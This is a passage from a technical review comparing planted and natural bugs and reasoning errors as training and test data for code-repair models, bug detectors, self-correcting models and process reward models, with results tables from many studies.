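In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) compared planted and natural bugs more closely by giving a repair model different faulty programs for the same 127 tasks. One set contained correct human solutions in which annotators had planted one to four small edits. Two others contained failed solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b, respectively. A fourth contained failed model solutions that annotators had edited further.

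The repair model was also Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In the basic training method, called self-play, it alternated between planting bugs in correct programs and repairing them. It earned a reward for planting bugs that it could repair only some of the time. The improved method added 900 reference bugs drawn equally from the four sources. These served as extra repair exercises and as models for the planted bugs, since the planter now earned more for edits that resembled them. The main results were:

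| Training | Repaired bugs planted by annotators | Repaired natural errors by Qwen | Repaired natural errors by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Self-play | 63.7% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Self-play with reference bugs | 65.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

With self-play, Qwen repaired about seven more tasks containing the annotators' bugs, seven more containing gpt-oss's errors and two more containing its own. One would expect a smaller gain on its own errors if planted bugs do little to help a model notice its own mistakes, but with so few tasks, the difference could be chance.

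The published figures are also inconsistent. In a second set of results from Choi and colleagues, the self-play model scored 31.7% on the annotators' bugs, far below the untrained model, and 12.6% and 15.0% on the natural errors. Performance on human-planted bugs declined late in self-play, so the two sets may come from different stages of training. It is therefore uncertain how well plain self-play transfers, but the model trained with reference bugs scored about the same in both sets.

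The reference bugs helped mainly when they were used both as exercises and as models for planting new bugs. The average repair rate across the four sources was 29.1% for plain self-play, 29.5% with the reference bugs only as exercises, 30.9% with them only as models, and 36.1% with them as both. As few as 50 reference bugs brought some improvement. These results support using a modest number of natural errors to guide a larger supply of planted ones, at least for repairing short Python functions.

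Repair rates exaggerate how much harder natural errors would be for a critic than planted ones. The annotators put their bugs into human solutions that were otherwise correct, while a failed model solution may have to be rethought. Without seeing any test results, GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the annotators' bugs, but only 19.7% of Qwen's errors and 17.3% of gpt-oss's. With the test results, it repaired 44.9% of Qwen's errors and 50.4% of gpt-oss's, while its rate on the annotators' bugs stayed at 67.7%. Some of its trouble with the natural errors evidently came from not knowing what the tests required. A critic has to notice that something is wrong, which may be easier than writing a program that passes.

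### Models that do the tampering

Several groups have since trained models to insert bugs, as McAleese and colleagues proposed, but mostly to imitate human mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained their model on reversed human fixes, giving it the complete correct file and letting it choose where and how to change it. This could teach the model where bugs tend to occur as well as what they look like. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes models trained to insert bugs using pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people. These models often returned the original unchanged when asked to write out the whole faulty program, but did better when they had to produce only the edit.

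Neither method aims at the errors of a particular model. That would require many examples of the model's natural bugs, which are harder to obtain than human fixes. *Tricky²* (2026), which used GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b to add bugs to faulty human programs, describes natural model errors as more realistic but calls collecting them at scale "infeasible". It cites limited access to code bases and the difficulty of establishing which code a model wrote. These obstacles are less serious for a company that can run its own model on tasks with tests, as Choi and colleagues did on a small scale.

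A planter trained on one version of a generator could also become outdated as the generator changes. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic proposed tests to expose errors in a generator's programs while the generator learned to avoid them. Over three rounds, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. A critic that kept training stayed above 39%, even though its generator improved more, so the fixed critic's decline was probably not due only to its generator making fewer errors.

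### Bugs that someone has already fixed

The detected-bug test also does not show how many of a critic's other findings are real. *PROBE* (2026) offers newer evidence on this. It collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 code bases on a chosen date and that maintainers later fixed, then had ten leading models search the code from that date. The models tended to agree with one another about where the bugs were, but not with the maintainers.

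Agreement among models doesn't prove them right, since they could all wrongly report the same bugs. Still, maintainers choose which bugs to fix, for instance based on user complaints, so a critic can score poorly on a list of fixed bugs while finding real ones that nobody has dealt with. CriticGPT's scores may also have understated the real bugs it found, since its raters had a description of one detected bug but had to judge any other reported problem themselves.

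## Bug detectors trained on mechanically altered programs

CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT shrank on natural bugs, but some older bug detectors became nearly useless on them. These detectors are small neural networks that read one function, decide whether it contains a bug and locate it. Researchers had too few real bugs for training, so they mostly used mutants, which are programs mechanically altered to contain bugs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) noted that such detectors often exceeded 90% accuracy on new mutants. When the detectors scanned real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were right. The natural bugs in this research are human programmers' mistakes, so the results may not fully apply to bugs that models make.

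### Three bugs that a small edit can create

He and colleagues studied three kinds of bug in Python. Their detectors found the first and last examples below in public software. The operator example comes from a similar study by Richter and Wehrheim (2022), *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*

| Kind of bug | Faulty line | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | `y_px < 1e-4 or x_px > 1e-4` (the end of a longer condition) | `x_px` should be `y_px` |
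| Wrong operator | `if self.app.mount.status != 0:` | The function should stop when the status is zero, so `!=` should be `==` |
| Swapped arguments | `np.savetxt(streamlines, out_file + '.txt')` | The file name should come first |

A program can plant any of these by picking a random spot in a correct function and making the corresponding change. To find real examples, He and colleagues searched the history of public projects for edits that reversed such a change, such as by replacing one variable with another. They found 1,309 variable misuses, 1,719 wrong operators and 933 swapped arguments. They used half of the data for training and the rest for tuning and testing. They kept each project's code in one part of the split so that a detector couldn't benefit from having seen other code by the same team.

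This search could only find bugs that the planting rules could also have produced, so the real bugs it found were necessarily of the same kind as the planted ones. The two sets could still differ in which variables were confused and in what sort of code the confusion occurred.

### Unrealistic bugs and an unrealistic ratio

Jingxuan He and colleagues tested a detector of variable misuse, a bug in which code uses the wrong variable, on three sets of functions. It was nearly perfect on the first set, which had 336 correct functions and 336 with a planted bug. In the second set, they replaced the planted bugs with 336 real ones, and precision fell by 7 percentage points and recall by 56. In the third, they kept the real bugs but increased the number of correct functions to 61,539, and precision dropped to 3%.

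So the unrealistic bugs mainly hid a recall problem, and the unrealistic ratio hid a precision problem. A similar detector, also trained only on mutants, caught 119 of the 336 real bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. If it had caught all 336 bugs with the same number of false alarms, only 9% of its alarms would have been right, so better recall alone could not have made it usable.

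Even the third set favored the detectors, because it had one bug for every 183 sound functions, while He and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in 2,000 for real software. But a function counted as sound if nobody had fixed a bug of that kind in it, so a few of the false alarms may have been real bugs.

### Planted bugs first, real bugs second

He and colleagues' remedy was to train in two stages, a recipe that researchers also use for grammar correction. The detector first trained on about 150,000 sound functions and a mutant of each. It then trained on a few hundred real bugs among roughly 100,000 sound functions. The table compares this with other ways of training. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on the realistic test set:

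| Training | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants only, half of the functions buggy | 3%, 35% | 10%, 49% | 1%, 40% |
| Real bugs only | 0%, 0% | 48%, 26% | 0%, 0% |
| Mutants and real bugs in one stage | 6%, 24% | 13%, 42% | 2%, 33% |
| Mutants, then mutants among mostly sound code | 36%, 6% | 27%, 6% | 44%, 8% |
| Mutants, then real bugs among mostly sound code | 65%, 14% | 52%, 44% | 74%, 6% |

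The last two rows differ only in whether the second stage used planted or real bugs. For variable misuse, using real bugs raised the number caught from 21 to 46 and lowered false alarms from 38 to 25. For wrong operators, the number caught rose from 29 to 216. For swapped arguments, the number caught fell from 19 to 14, though false alarms also fell, from 24 to 5.

Two-stage training also made the detectors much less likely to raise an alarm. The variable-misuse detector caught 46 bugs, compared with 119 after training on mutants alone. To allow for this, He and colleagues also compared average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across all possible alarm thresholds. Average precision was three to four times as high with two-stage training as with training on mutants alone or on all the data at once, except for swapped arguments, where two-stage training had no clear advantage.

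The ratio of buggy to sound code in training affected more than how cautiously the detectors raised alarms. When the second stage used the same real bugs but only an equal number of sound functions, average precision was 7% for variable misuse and 20% for wrong operators, compared with 21% and 40% at the original ratio. Average precision doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so the additional sound code must have helped the detectors tell buggy functions from sound ones.

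The large gain for wrong operators comes partly from flagging poor style rather than bugs. He and colleagues ran the finished detectors on other public projects and inspected 100 warnings of each kind. Of the operator warnings, 6 were bugs and 80 were lapses in code quality, mostly comparisons that work but break Python's conventions. Programmers had corrected such lapses in the past, so the search for real bugs had collected them too, and the detector learned to flag them. The results for variable misuse were better, with 50 bugs, 10 quality issues and 40 false alarms. For swapped arguments, only 20 of the 100 warnings were useful, and the 74% precision in the table is based on just 19 warnings.

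Richter and Wehrheim tested the same recipe with far more real data, about 33,000 fixes of bugs that a programmer could repair by changing a single word or symbol. The table shows how often their detector found the exact location of a bug:

| Training | Real bugs located | Mutants located | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants only | 30.9% | 84.5% | 33.4% |
| Real bugs only | 16.1% | 8.6% | 19.3% |
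| Mutants, then real bugs | 44.2% | 76.0% | 29.5% |
| Mutants, then mutants in functions that once had a real bug | 32.6% | 85.1% | 27.7% |

Training on real bugs made the detector better at finding real bugs and worse at finding mutants, so choosing a detector by its score on mutants would have ruled out the one that was best at finding real bugs.

Richter and Wehrheim tested whether planted bugs only need a more realistic setting (last row). They took functions that programmers had repaired and planted a random bug in the repaired version. This helped very little, and they suspect that even the small gain came from the larger number of mutants. Apparently, planting a bug in the right function is not enough if the bug itself is unlikely.

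### More natural and more difficult planted bugs

*Learning Defect Prediction from Unrealistic Data* (Alrashedy, Hellendoorn and Orso, 2023) compares an unlikely, randomly planted bug with a real one. The planted bug passes `args` as the first argument of a constructor, where Python programmers always write `self`. In the real bug, a function calculates a relative change as `abs((new - old) / old)` when it should divide by `new`. Both versions look reasonable, and nothing in the rest of the function shows which the programmer needed.

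They tried to filter out the implausible bugs. A neural network turned each program into a list of numbers, and they kept the artificial examples whose numbers were closest to those of a real example. In several tests, training on the closest 10% worked better than training on any other selection, including the full set. But the numbers represent the whole function, so the filter may have favoured functions that resembled the real ones over bugs that were realistic.

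Other methods try to plant better bugs. SemSeed takes real fixes and replaces their names and values with placeholders, which gives a general pattern for planting similar bugs elsewhere (*The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*, 2023). In *Learning Realistic Mutations* (2022), Richter and Wehrheim instead drew the faulty replacements from a language model. These replacements reproduced real bugs nearly 70% better than the mutants used in software testing, and detectors trained on the replacements performed better. The gains can be small, though. *DeepMutants* (2021) reports a 5.82% improvement on real bugs from mutants that better fit their context.

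Planted bugs can also be made harder to detect instead of more natural. BugLab trains a bug planter and a detector together, so the planter learns which bugs the detector misses. He et al. compared it with random planting, using a different type of network. For variable misuse, BugLab raised recall on real bugs from 36% to 51%, but precision was about 1% with both methods. The benefit was clearer for wrong operators after both detectors had also trained on real bugs. The detector that started with BugLab's bugs then caught 32% of the real ones, compared with 12% for the one that started with random bugs, and its precision was slightly higher. For variable misuse, both detectors caught almost nothing after training on real bugs.

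BugFarm, the method in Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues' *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), targets a detector's weak spots. It identifies the statements that least influence how a model represents a function, then asks GPT-3.5 to plant bugs only there. One detector trained on another tool's bugs caught 58% of a third tool's bugs but only 41% of BugFarm's. Ibrahimzada and colleagues don't claim that their bugs resemble real ones. They also didn't train detectors on these bugs, so their results don't show whether training on them would help a detector find real ones.

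Their study did find a mismatch in the opposite direction. Detectors trained on planted bugs were right 69% to 78% of the time on bugs from a different planting tool. Detectors trained on real bugs were right only 49% to 58% of the time on planted bugs, where guessing would score 50%. A test made of planted bugs can therefore make a detector trained on real bugs look ineffective.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues suggest two reasons: real and planted bugs differ in nature, and the real bugs came from different projects than the test bugs. The detectors trained on planted bugs had an advantage because they had seen code from the test projects. All the test bugs were planted, so the comparison does not rule out that the detectors trained on real bugs were also weak in general.

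### Security flaws and newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find a large gap between test scores and performance on new real code, especially for detectors of security flaws. Planted flaws explain only part of this gap, because detectors trained on real flaws often fail on new code too. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a review, reports that the precision of VulDeePecker, an early detector, fell from 87% in the original tests to 11% on real code, and that retraining it on real code raised this only to 18%.

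Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, started with 33,360 training functions from Juliet, a set of small artificial programs with known flaws, and added real functions in steps to measure how much they helped. The first 42,000 real functions raised accuracy on real code from 62% to 90%. But flaws were so rare that a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate. The added code also changed the ratio of flawed to sound functions in training, so the improvement may not be due entirely to realism.

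F1, which is more informative here, rose from 31% with those 42,000 functions to almost 40% with four times as many. In a separate test on projects absent from the training data, F1 was just 18%, even though all the training data was real.

Poor labels can also make real training data less useful. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, trained detectors on several public collections of real flaws and tested them on a new, manually checked set. A detector trained on the BigVul collection was 78% accurate on other code from BigVul but only 52% accurate on the new set, where guessing scores 50%. According to earlier studies, only a quarter of BigVul's examples were valid. Training on a cleaned collection raised accuracy on the new set to 77%, and adding flaws written by a model raised it to 87%. However, some of the test examples came from the same model-based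 method, so part of the last gain may come from learning that method's style.

*Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports more encouraging F1 scores of 87% and 89% on the PrimeVul collection. It attributes them to cleaner, more balanced data and to the use of models already trained on code. But a second collection doesn't always contain new flaws. Li and colleagues found that 70% of the flaws in PrimeVul also appear in DiverseVul, another public collection.

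The most direct recent comparison of artificial and real training bugs concerns crashes in Java programs. For *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) found only 170 suitable real bugs with fixes, so they had a Claude model write 4,275 similar pairs of buggy and fixed functions. The artificial functions reproduced the faults well but contained less unrelated code than real ones, and the longer ones were shorter than their real counterparts.

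They trained seven small detectors on the artificial pairs and tested them on the real ones. The score was the probability that a detector rates a random buggy function as more suspicious than a random fixed one, so guessing gives 0.50. The seven detectors scored between 0.55 and 0.61, and a detector trained on real pairs scored about 0.64. Training on real pairs gave only slightly better results, but there were far fewer of them, so each may have been much more useful for training than an artificial pair.

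Eslamloo and Roy removed every artificial pair modelled on a bug in the test. When they instead left those pairs in, one detector's score jumped to 0.83, although no function was an exact copy. Anyone who models planted bugs on real ones therefore has to keep the real ones out of the test.

Without special training, the large language models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged about 97% of the buggy functions, but they also flagged 59% of the fixed ones. Some of those flags may have been correct, since a fixed function could still crash in the same way at another point.

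GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better when they saw the two versions side by side and had to pick the buggy one. Fixes usually add code, so always picking the shorter version was right 85% of the time. Small detectors trained on artificial pairs were right only 70% to 75% of the time, and they did no better than guessing on the 36 pairs where the fix didn't make the code longer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on more than 94% of those 36 pairs. They could evidently recognise most of the faults when they could see the fix, so their false alarms on single functions may come from missing context. For example, a function that fails on an empty value is a problem only if other code can pass it one, and the models couldn't see that code.

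## Mathematics: corrupted steps and models' own mistakes

Planted and natural bugs in code are hard to compare exactly because the same fault can take many forms. The comparison is easier in simple mathematics, where a solution consists of short steps. A program can find the first wrong step, and researchers can check whether a planted error matches a model's own error digit for digit. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025) used such problems to test whether closely matched planted errors teach a model to catch its own, and found that they mostly didn't.

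### Planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues worked with three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, they trained two versions of each model, one on correct solutions only and the other on a mixture. In the mixture, 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four planted errors at random places.

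A program planted errors by replacing one correct step with three steps. In one example, the correct step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The program first wrote the sum as 106,252, then added the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", then gave the correct step.

A language model normally learns to imitate all of its training text, which here would have included the wrong sums. Wu and colleagues therefore masked the incorrect step, so that the model could read it but learned to write only the admission and the correction.

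Wu and colleagues modeled the planted multiplication errors on real ones. They inspected the mistakes of two models trained on correct solutions and wrote six rules to reproduce them. Half of the planted errors in additions were wrong carries, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a random number. They then adjusted the error frequencies to make a separate Gemma 2 model as accurate as possible, so they chose the final mix for usefulness and not strictly for realism. In Sudoku, half of the planted errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell where more than one number was still possible.

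For the main test, the researchers cut a solution off right after its first error and had the trained model continue. The error came either from the planting program or from the sibling that had seen only correct solutions. The sibling's errors are natural, and they are about as close to the tested model's own errors as another model's can be. The tested model got credit for recognising an error if it admitted a mistake in the next step, and for correcting it if the step after that was right. The paper gives these figures:

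| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Sibling's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Recognition dropped steeply in every combination of model and task except Qwen2.5 on multiplication. Training on planted errors had only a small effect on final answers. It raised multiplication accuracy by less than five percentage points. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama, and not at all for Gemma.

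Wu and colleagues report that models which recognised an error without correcting it almost always repeated it. They also report that Qwen2.5 repeated the original error in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct a natural multiplication error. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the first would mean that Qwen2.5 repeated nearly 38% of the natural errors, the share it recognised but failed to correct, while the second puts the figure at only 15%. Repetition was evidently common, but its exact frequency is unclear.

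### How close was the match?

Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the planted errors and the model's own. They think the planted errors covered the natural ones well overall but didn't reproduce the way a model's errors depend on context.

To measure coverage, they collected 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors from each model and cut each one off just before the first wrong step. The planting program then produced 10,000 wrong versions of that step. The natural error counted as covered if any of these versions matched it exactly. Coverage was 95.3% for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

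This is a generous measure, because an error that the program produces once in 10,000 tries counts as much as one it produces constantly. A second measurement took frequency into account. The program had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact natural error for 70% of Qwen2.5's solutions, but only 30% of Gemma's.

In both measurements, the planting program wrote an error at the step where the model had gone wrong, so only the content of the errors was compared, not their location. During training, the program chose steps at random, so it presumably planted many errors in steps that the model usually gets right. Wu and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing the location and saw no benefit, but they don't describe these methods in detail.

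They also measured coverage only for multiplication, while the worst drop, from 94% to 8%, was in Sudoku. The Sudoku results therefore don't directly support their main finding, that planted errors fail even when they closely match natural ones. The planted Sudoku errors may not have been very realistic.

The multiplication results fit the mismatch explanation in one respect. Qwen2.5 had the lowest coverage, but the planting program reproduced its errors most often, and its recognition rate dropped the least. However, the Qwen2.5 model was also a mathematics specialist, and its sibling solved 92% of the multiplication problems, compared with 2% for Llama's sibling. Qwen2.5 may have recognised more errors because it was better at arithmetic, and a comparison of three models can't separate the two explanations.

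Shared blind spots could also explain the results. If the trained model only compares each step with the one it would have written itself, it will accept any sibling's error that it would have made too. If something else prompts it to mark the step as wrong, it will still repeat the error when it rewrites the step. Wu and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that a model may learn to check a step without learning to use the result when it tries again.

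They chose Sudoku to rule out the possibility that models miss natural errors only because checking is too hard. Checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, but checking a Sudoku move only requires looking at the row, column and box. If difficulty were the reason, models should have done better in Sudoku, but Qwen2.5 did far worse. This result is still consistent with the comparison strategy, since a model that only compares a move with its own preferred move never checks the rules.

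A separate critic could do better than these self-correcting models because it only has to detect errors, and the models detected errors more often than they fixed them. The models are also tiny by today's standards.

### Natural errors from an earlier version of the model

Natural errors can still be the wrong ones to train on. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve competition problems, then to fix any errors and answer again. Without special training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

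The researchers then paired the model's own wrong answers with correct answers to the same problems, and trained it to turn the wrong answer into the correct one. After this training, 52.4% of first attempts and 54.2% of second attempts were correct. This gain of 1.8 points came mostly from the model leaving its correct answers alone. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 3.6%, while the share that went from wrong to right barely rose, from 4.6% to 5.4%. When the researchers added pairs of two correct answers to discourage needless changes, no problem went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so both attempts had the same accuracy.

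Kumar and colleagues also tracked the correction rate during training. The rate kept rising on a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, even for problems outside the training set, but it fell substantially on first attempts that the model wrote during training. The training errors were all natural errors by the same model, made before training began. Training had changed the model's answers, and its skill at correcting the old ones didn't carry over to the new ones.

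Their method, SCoRe, avoids this by having the model write both attempts throughout training, so that it always practises on its current errors. It uses reinforcement learning, with rewards from an answer checker. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt while keeping its first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second stage, it is rewarded for both attempts, with a bonus for improving on its first answer. On the competition problems, the untrained model lost 11.2 points between its first and second attempts. SCoRe raised this change by 15.6 points, so the trained model must have gained about 4.4.

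SCoRe's success is only partly evidence for using on-policy errors, because SCoRe also replaced imitation with rewards and added safeguards so that the model wouldn't stop changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues' results on old and new first attempts are better evidence that errors go out of date, because the training method was the same and only the source of the errors differed.

### Pretraining on planted errors

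A third study, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reports clear benefits from planted errors. It trained models from scratch on program-generated word problems. A problem might describe how the number of backpacks in one room of a school depends on the numbers in several others. Each solution step calculates one quantity. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, so the main difficulty is finding an order in which the quantities can be calculated.

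The mistake models most often make in these problems is to start calculating a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. The previous part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), traced most of these mistakes to the model's internal state, which wrongly represented a quantity as ready to calculate or as necessary. The planted errors imitated these mistakes, and the correct step immediately followed each one.

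Models trained on these solutions solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Within a reasonable range, more errors gave better results. Even when about half of the steps had planted errors, the models rarely made mistakes when solving problems. Ye and colleagues didn't need to mask the wrong steps.

Cruder errors worked nearly as well. To make them, the researchers simply copied a random later step of the solution to an earlier place and presented the step that belonged there as the correction. Some of these "errors" weren't errors at all, because the steps could have come in either order. But many were realistic, because a step that comes too early often uses numbers that aren't available yet, which is the mistake that models naturally make. The result therefore doesn't show that realism is unimportant.

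The same study measured how much harder a model's own mistakes are to detect. A simple classifier read the internal state of a model trained only on correct solutions and predicted whether the quantity the model had just named was ready to be worked out. The classifier was right 99% of the time over all possible quantities, but only about 60% of the time when the model had actually made a mistake. A test on randomly chosen wrong steps would probably have made it look almost perfect.

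The classifier was still useful. Accuracy improved when Ye and colleagues had the model rewrite each step the classifier flagged, up to ten times per solution.

### Why one study found gains and another didn't

The two studies trained their models at different stages. Ye and colleagues planted errors in the pretraining data. When they instead started with a model already trained on error-free solutions and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, planted errors did not significantly improve it. Adjusting the whole model did help, but it took so much data that it resembled further pretraining. Wu and colleagues also started with models that had already been trained, so they may have trained them too little.

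The studies also measured success differently. Ye and colleagues looked mainly at final accuracy, which can rise because a model catches more errors or because it makes fewer. Seeing a wrong step next to the right one might teach a model to avoid the wrong one, and something like this probably happened in the Sudoku experiment. Qwen2.5 recognised only 8% of its sibling model's errors, and catching errors at that rate could have fixed at most 8% of the failed puzzles. But its accuracy rose by about ten points, so at least part of the gain must have come from something else.

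The third difference is the type of error. Once a model has written down the name of a quantity, it can check whether the necessary numbers are there, which is easier than choosing the right quantity in the first place. But to check a long sum, a model has to add the numbers again, with the same weaknesses as before.

Together, the studies suggest that planted errors can make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at noticing its own mistakes. Only the second ability matters for a critic, and Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about it, although their models are small and coverage figures for Sudoku are missing.

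### Two tests for process reward models

Process reward models, which score each step of a finished solution for correctness, are the closest thing to a critic in this research. Two well-known tests for these models take their errors from different sources.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses natural errors. It collects 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems that range from primary school to olympiad level. Three to five mathematicians marked the first wrong step in each solution, and at least three had to agree. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the mathematicians couldn't agree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed especially hard cases, so ProcessBench probably lacks some of the subtlest natural errors.

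*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses planted errors. GPT-4o introduced a specified kind of flaw into correct solutions from PRM800K, a large collection of model solutions with human labels for each step. The 6,216 examples fall into nine categories. One consists of correct alternative solutions, and two others concern redundant steps and circular reasoning. Volunteers checked a tenth of the examples and found that over 92% of the changes were correct and reasonable.

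Several models have taken both tests:

| Model | PRMBench (mostly planted) | ProcessBench (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 41.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 or 36.2 | 42.1 |

o1-mini, GPT-4o and QwQ are general models that received instructions to act as critics, and the others are process reward models. All of them are now old. The two columns use different scales, so a higher number in one doesn't mean that its errors are easier. Random guessing scores 50 on PRMBench, and people score 83.8.

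PRMBench, which uses planted errors, separates some models poorly. o1-mini scores 26 points higher than GPT-4o on natural errors but only two points higher on PRMBench, where it was tested on a sample of 394 examples to save money. QwQ beats GPT-4o by almost ten points on natural errors but scores below it on PRMBench. Someone choosing between these critics by PRMBench alone could easily pick the one that is worse at finding natural errors.

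For process reward models, the rankings agree better. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on both tests for eleven main models, including two of the researchers' own. The rank correlation is about 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of the disagreement comes from Skywork-PRM-7B, for which Song and colleagues published two scores. Pala and colleagues used the lower one, 36.2. With the higher one, the correlation rises to about 0.81.

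The scoring rules probably explain part of the remaining disagreement. ProcessBench takes the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which is low whenever either accuracy is low. PRMBench's formula penalizes a model less for accepting almost every step. The RLHFlow model in the table accepted 95% of the correct steps in PRMBench and caught only 13% of the wrong ones, but still scored 54.2.

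Song and colleagues published such a breakdown for four of the models in the table, so their PRMBench results can be converted to a harmonic mean as well:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Harmonic mean | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 68 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 44 | 42.1 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 35 | 41.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 23 | 26.6 |

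The four models now rank in the same order on both tests. Four models are too few to prove much, and the similar numbers may be a coincidence, since ProcessBench scores whole solutions and PRMBench scores single steps. But the matching order is a reason to compare scoring rules before concluding that planted and natural errors favour different critics.

Planted and natural errors also occur in different places. ProcessBench solutions have about seven steps on average, and many of the natural errors come near the beginning. PRMBench solutions average 13.4 steps, with the first planted error at about the eighth. Song and colleagues found that process reward models such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval were better at catching errors that came later in the solution, while the commercial models were about equally good throughout. The late position of the planted errors may therefore inflate the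 process reward models' scores.

PRMBench contains altered versions of solutions from PRM800K, including some from its training portion. Models trained on PRM800K may therefore have seen the original solutions with every step marked as correct. This could help them detect the altered steps, or lead them to accept steps that look familiar. These models have no obvious advantage in the rankings.

### Adding corrupted steps to the training data

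Most process reward models learn from natural errors, which people or other models have labelled step by step. Two projects tested whether planted errors could also help.

The first was VersaPRM (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a process reward model for 14 subjects, including law and biology. A small Llama model generated 84,098 solutions to exam questions, and a larger Llama model looked for the first bad step in each and found one in 47,163 of them. VersaPRM was trained on this material. Using its scores to weight a majority vote over 16 solutions to each question gave 61.2% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for an unweighted vote.

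The researchers then had the larger model corrupt steps in correct solutions. For each one, they gave it the whole solution and the definitions of two error types, drawn at random from five, such as a factual error or a contradiction of an earlier step. They asked it to pick a suitable place and write a wrong step that looked natural there. This produced 73,829 planted errors, which outnumbered the natural ones.

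Zeng and colleagues report that adding planted errors didn't significantly improve the model, though in a note on one chart they report a gain under weighted voting in subjects far from mathematics. The finished VersaPRM doesn't use the planted errors.

This result shows that planted errors added little to a large natural supply, as the theory of combining the two kinds of data would predict. It doesn't show what they could do alone. The test was also indirect, because VersaPRM had to help choose among natural solutions and could have become better at locating errors without changing which answer won the vote. Still, the planted errors mostly didn't help, even though they were accurately labelled and the natural labels were far from perfect. In a manual check of 90 solutions, the researchers agreed with 83% of the natural labels on supposedly correct solutions and 70% of those on supposedly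 faulty ones.

In the second project, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) planted errors by rule in chains of logical deductions that a program had proved correct. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true, but the corrupted step concludes that the second is also false. The program then confirmed that each corrupted step was wrong, usually by checking that its conclusion didn't follow from the steps before it. The researchers then had the chains rewritten as ordinary sentences.

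Their method also recalculates every later step from the false conclusion, so a critic can't find the error just by looking for a contradiction with the next line.

Planted errors of this kind can be hard to find. In 100 corrupted chains of seven to ten steps, Gemini 3.1 located the first error 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and GPT-4o 16%. But the errors cover a narrow range. More than half of the 20,000 training examples confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one of". These mistakes are natural for someone working through logic puzzles, but they are probably not the main weakness of a model that solves olympiad problems.

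Chi and Wang trained two small models on these examples and had each choose the best of eight natural solutions to a range of reasoning questions. When the trained Qwen-2.5-7B chose, average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 56.7% when the untrained model chose and 54.0% for a majority vote.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model reached 59.1%, up from 52.8% for the untrained one. It is unclear whether it also beat a majority vote, because the paper reports an average of 57.4% for the vote, but the seven scores behind that figure average 60.9%. One of the seven, for questions about time, is higher than the share of questions for which any of the eight solutions was correct. That is impossible, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

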